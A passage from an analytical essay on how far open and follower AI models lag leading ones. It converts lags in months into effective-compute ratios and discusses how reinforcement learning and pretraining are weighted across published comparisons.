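Individual pairs of models fit the formula even less well. DeepSeek-R1 used about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, while Ho cites a speculative guess of 4 × 10^25 for OpenAI's o1. Raschka puts R1 130 days behind o1, and closing a tenfold gap in that time implies a rate of about 640-fold a year. In the data published with *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months*, xAI's Grok 4 has a capability score of 147.4 and about 86 times as much training compute as Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, which scored 148.2 less than seven months later. That implies a rate of about 3,100-fold a year. Nobody expects such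 rates to last. The followers probably already had much more efficient methods, so the compute ratio overstated the leaders' real advantage, and some of the compute estimates may be wrong.

Lags also change from one generation to the next. SemiAnalysis' *Are open models catching up* compared models on a composite of four benchmarks, scaled so that the best result of each era counts as 100. Meta's Llama 2 scored 39.9 against 75.7 for GPT-3.5 Turbo. In December 2024, DeepSeek V3 scored 94.1 and GPT-4o scored 95.5. A gap calculated from either comparison alone would be a poor guide to the long-run difference in compute.

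### Different lags on different tasks

A model can lag by different amounts on different tasks. AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, tested Z.ai's GLM-5.2, released in June 2026. On narrow cybersecurity tasks, it performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older. On longer simulated attacks on whole networks, it matched only Claude Opus 4.5, which was seven months older. At the 16-fold annual rate, those lags imply effective-compute gaps of 2.5-fold and 5.0-fold between the same two developers.

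*How far behind are open models?* used 17 benchmarks and found open models 8 to 10 months behind on those with secret questions, compared with 4 to 6 months on public ones. A plausible reason is that developers train for the public tests, which they can't do when the questions are secret. At the 16-fold annual rate, the lag on secret questions implies a 6- to 10-fold gap in effective compute, about two and a half times the gap implied by the public tests.

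Epoch AI's results vary too. Epoch AI puts the average lag of open models since January 2026 at four months, or 8 points on its capability index, but its *Open-weight models* lists a lag of about seven months in understanding photographs of partly assembled furniture. Even on the general index, the same gap in points can correspond to different numbers of months. GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 also differ by 8 points, but OpenAI released them eight and a half months apart.

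The gap between A and B on a task that gains nothing from reasoning is 3-fold, or about 5 months at the 16-fold rate. On competition mathematics it is 19-fold, or 13 months, so an average of the two would be wrong for both tasks.

### When only reinforcement learning has grown

Redwood Research's *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?* estimates how much capability a tenfold increase in effective compute adds once AI systems match top human experts. Part of its evidence comes from OpenAI's o1-preview, o1 and o3. In competitive programming and on AIME, each successive model was about one standard deviation of human ability better than the last. OpenAI stated that o3 used ten times as much compute as o1, and the author thought the step from o1-preview to o1 was plausibly similar. A tenfold increase would then be worth about one standard deviation.

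A commenter pointed out that these tenfold increases applied only to RL. If o3 used equal amounts of compute for RL and pretraining, the two increases raised total training compute by factors of only 1.09 and 1.8, so a tenfold increase in effective compute should be worth more than one standard deviation.

The author agreed that the figure was probably too low, but only slightly. He thought o1 had used far less RL than was best for competitive programming, so most of the gain came from scaling RL. He expected similar numbers if OpenAI had scaled both stages in the best proportions. He also saw a possible argument in the opposite direction, since scaling up RL was easy at first and later increases may bring smaller gains.

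The disagreement is about the RL weight. If an OOM of RL adds one standard deviation and has Ord's weight of one third, an OOM of pretraining adds three, and growing both stages tenfold adds four. If growing both adds little more than RL alone, as the author expected, pretraining has almost no effect on these tasks and the RL weight is well above 1. A's lead in the two training stages would amount to 2.4 standard deviations under Ord's weight, but only a little over 1 by the author's account.

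Z.ai has since given an example of growth in a single stage. noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026) quotes the company's announcement that GLM-5.3 uses the same base model as GLM-5.2 and that "every gain comes from post-training", so the pretraining ratio between the two models is exactly 1.

### How published comparisons combine the stages

Published comparisons of leaders and followers mostly avoid stage weights.

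| Comparison | What it compares | Rule | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, *Keeping up with the GPTs* | Total compute budgets | Adding | About tenfold, partly offset by distillation |
| Epoch AI's estimates of training compute | Pretraining and post-training FLOP | Adding, with equal weights | One total per model |
| AI Futures Project | National chip stocks, adjusted for concentration in one project | Adding | Fivefold lead, worth 3–6 months |
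| Mozilla | Length of task that models can complete | None, since it measures the finished systems | 4.4 months, or a ratio of 1.74 |
| RAND | Technology, deployment and hardware gaps | Kept separate but linked | No single number |

Ho concludes from the total budgets that the smaller companies probably can't make up a tenfold disadvantage. He doubts that they discover better algorithms faster than their larger rivals, which have more compute for experiments and can pay more for researchers. Copying published ideas helps both sides. Of the methods he considers, only distillation clearly favours followers.

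Epoch AI's unweighted training sum for individual models also leaves out the compute used to generate synthetic data. By that sum, A has a 3.6-fold lead, which converts to under 6 months at the 16-fold rate. Ord's weights give a 6.5-fold lead, or 8 months at the same rate.

AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* explains why, in the group's scenario, a fivefold American advantage in chips produces a lead of only three to six months. Many companies share the American total, and the group argues that what matters is the compute concentrated in a single project. It puts OpenAI's share of the world's advanced compute at 5–10% and DeepSeek's at barely 1%. China can therefore shorten the lag by pooling its chips. If the fivefold ratio applied directly to the leading projects, a lag of three to six months would require the follower's effective compute to grow between 25-fold and 625-fold a year,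 so the short lead depends heavily on the assumption about concentration.

Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) converts in the other direction, from months to a ratio. It fits trends to measurements by the evaluator METR of the length of tasks models can complete, and finds open models 4.4 months behind closed ones. Closed models' task length doubles every 5.5 months, so the ratio is 2^(4.4/5.5), or 1.74. Open models' task length doubles every 3.9 months, which would give a ratio of 2.2. If both trends continued, open models would catch up in about 11 months. If both sides grew at the same rate, the lag would stay constant.

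RAND, a policy research organisation, models competition between two economies developing advanced AI. Its model tracks separate gaps in technology quality, deployment intensity, hardware capacity and sometimes capital, and these gaps affect one another over time. A lead in one area can therefore produce a lead in another. The calculation for A and B can't represent this because it treats the three stage ratios as fixed.
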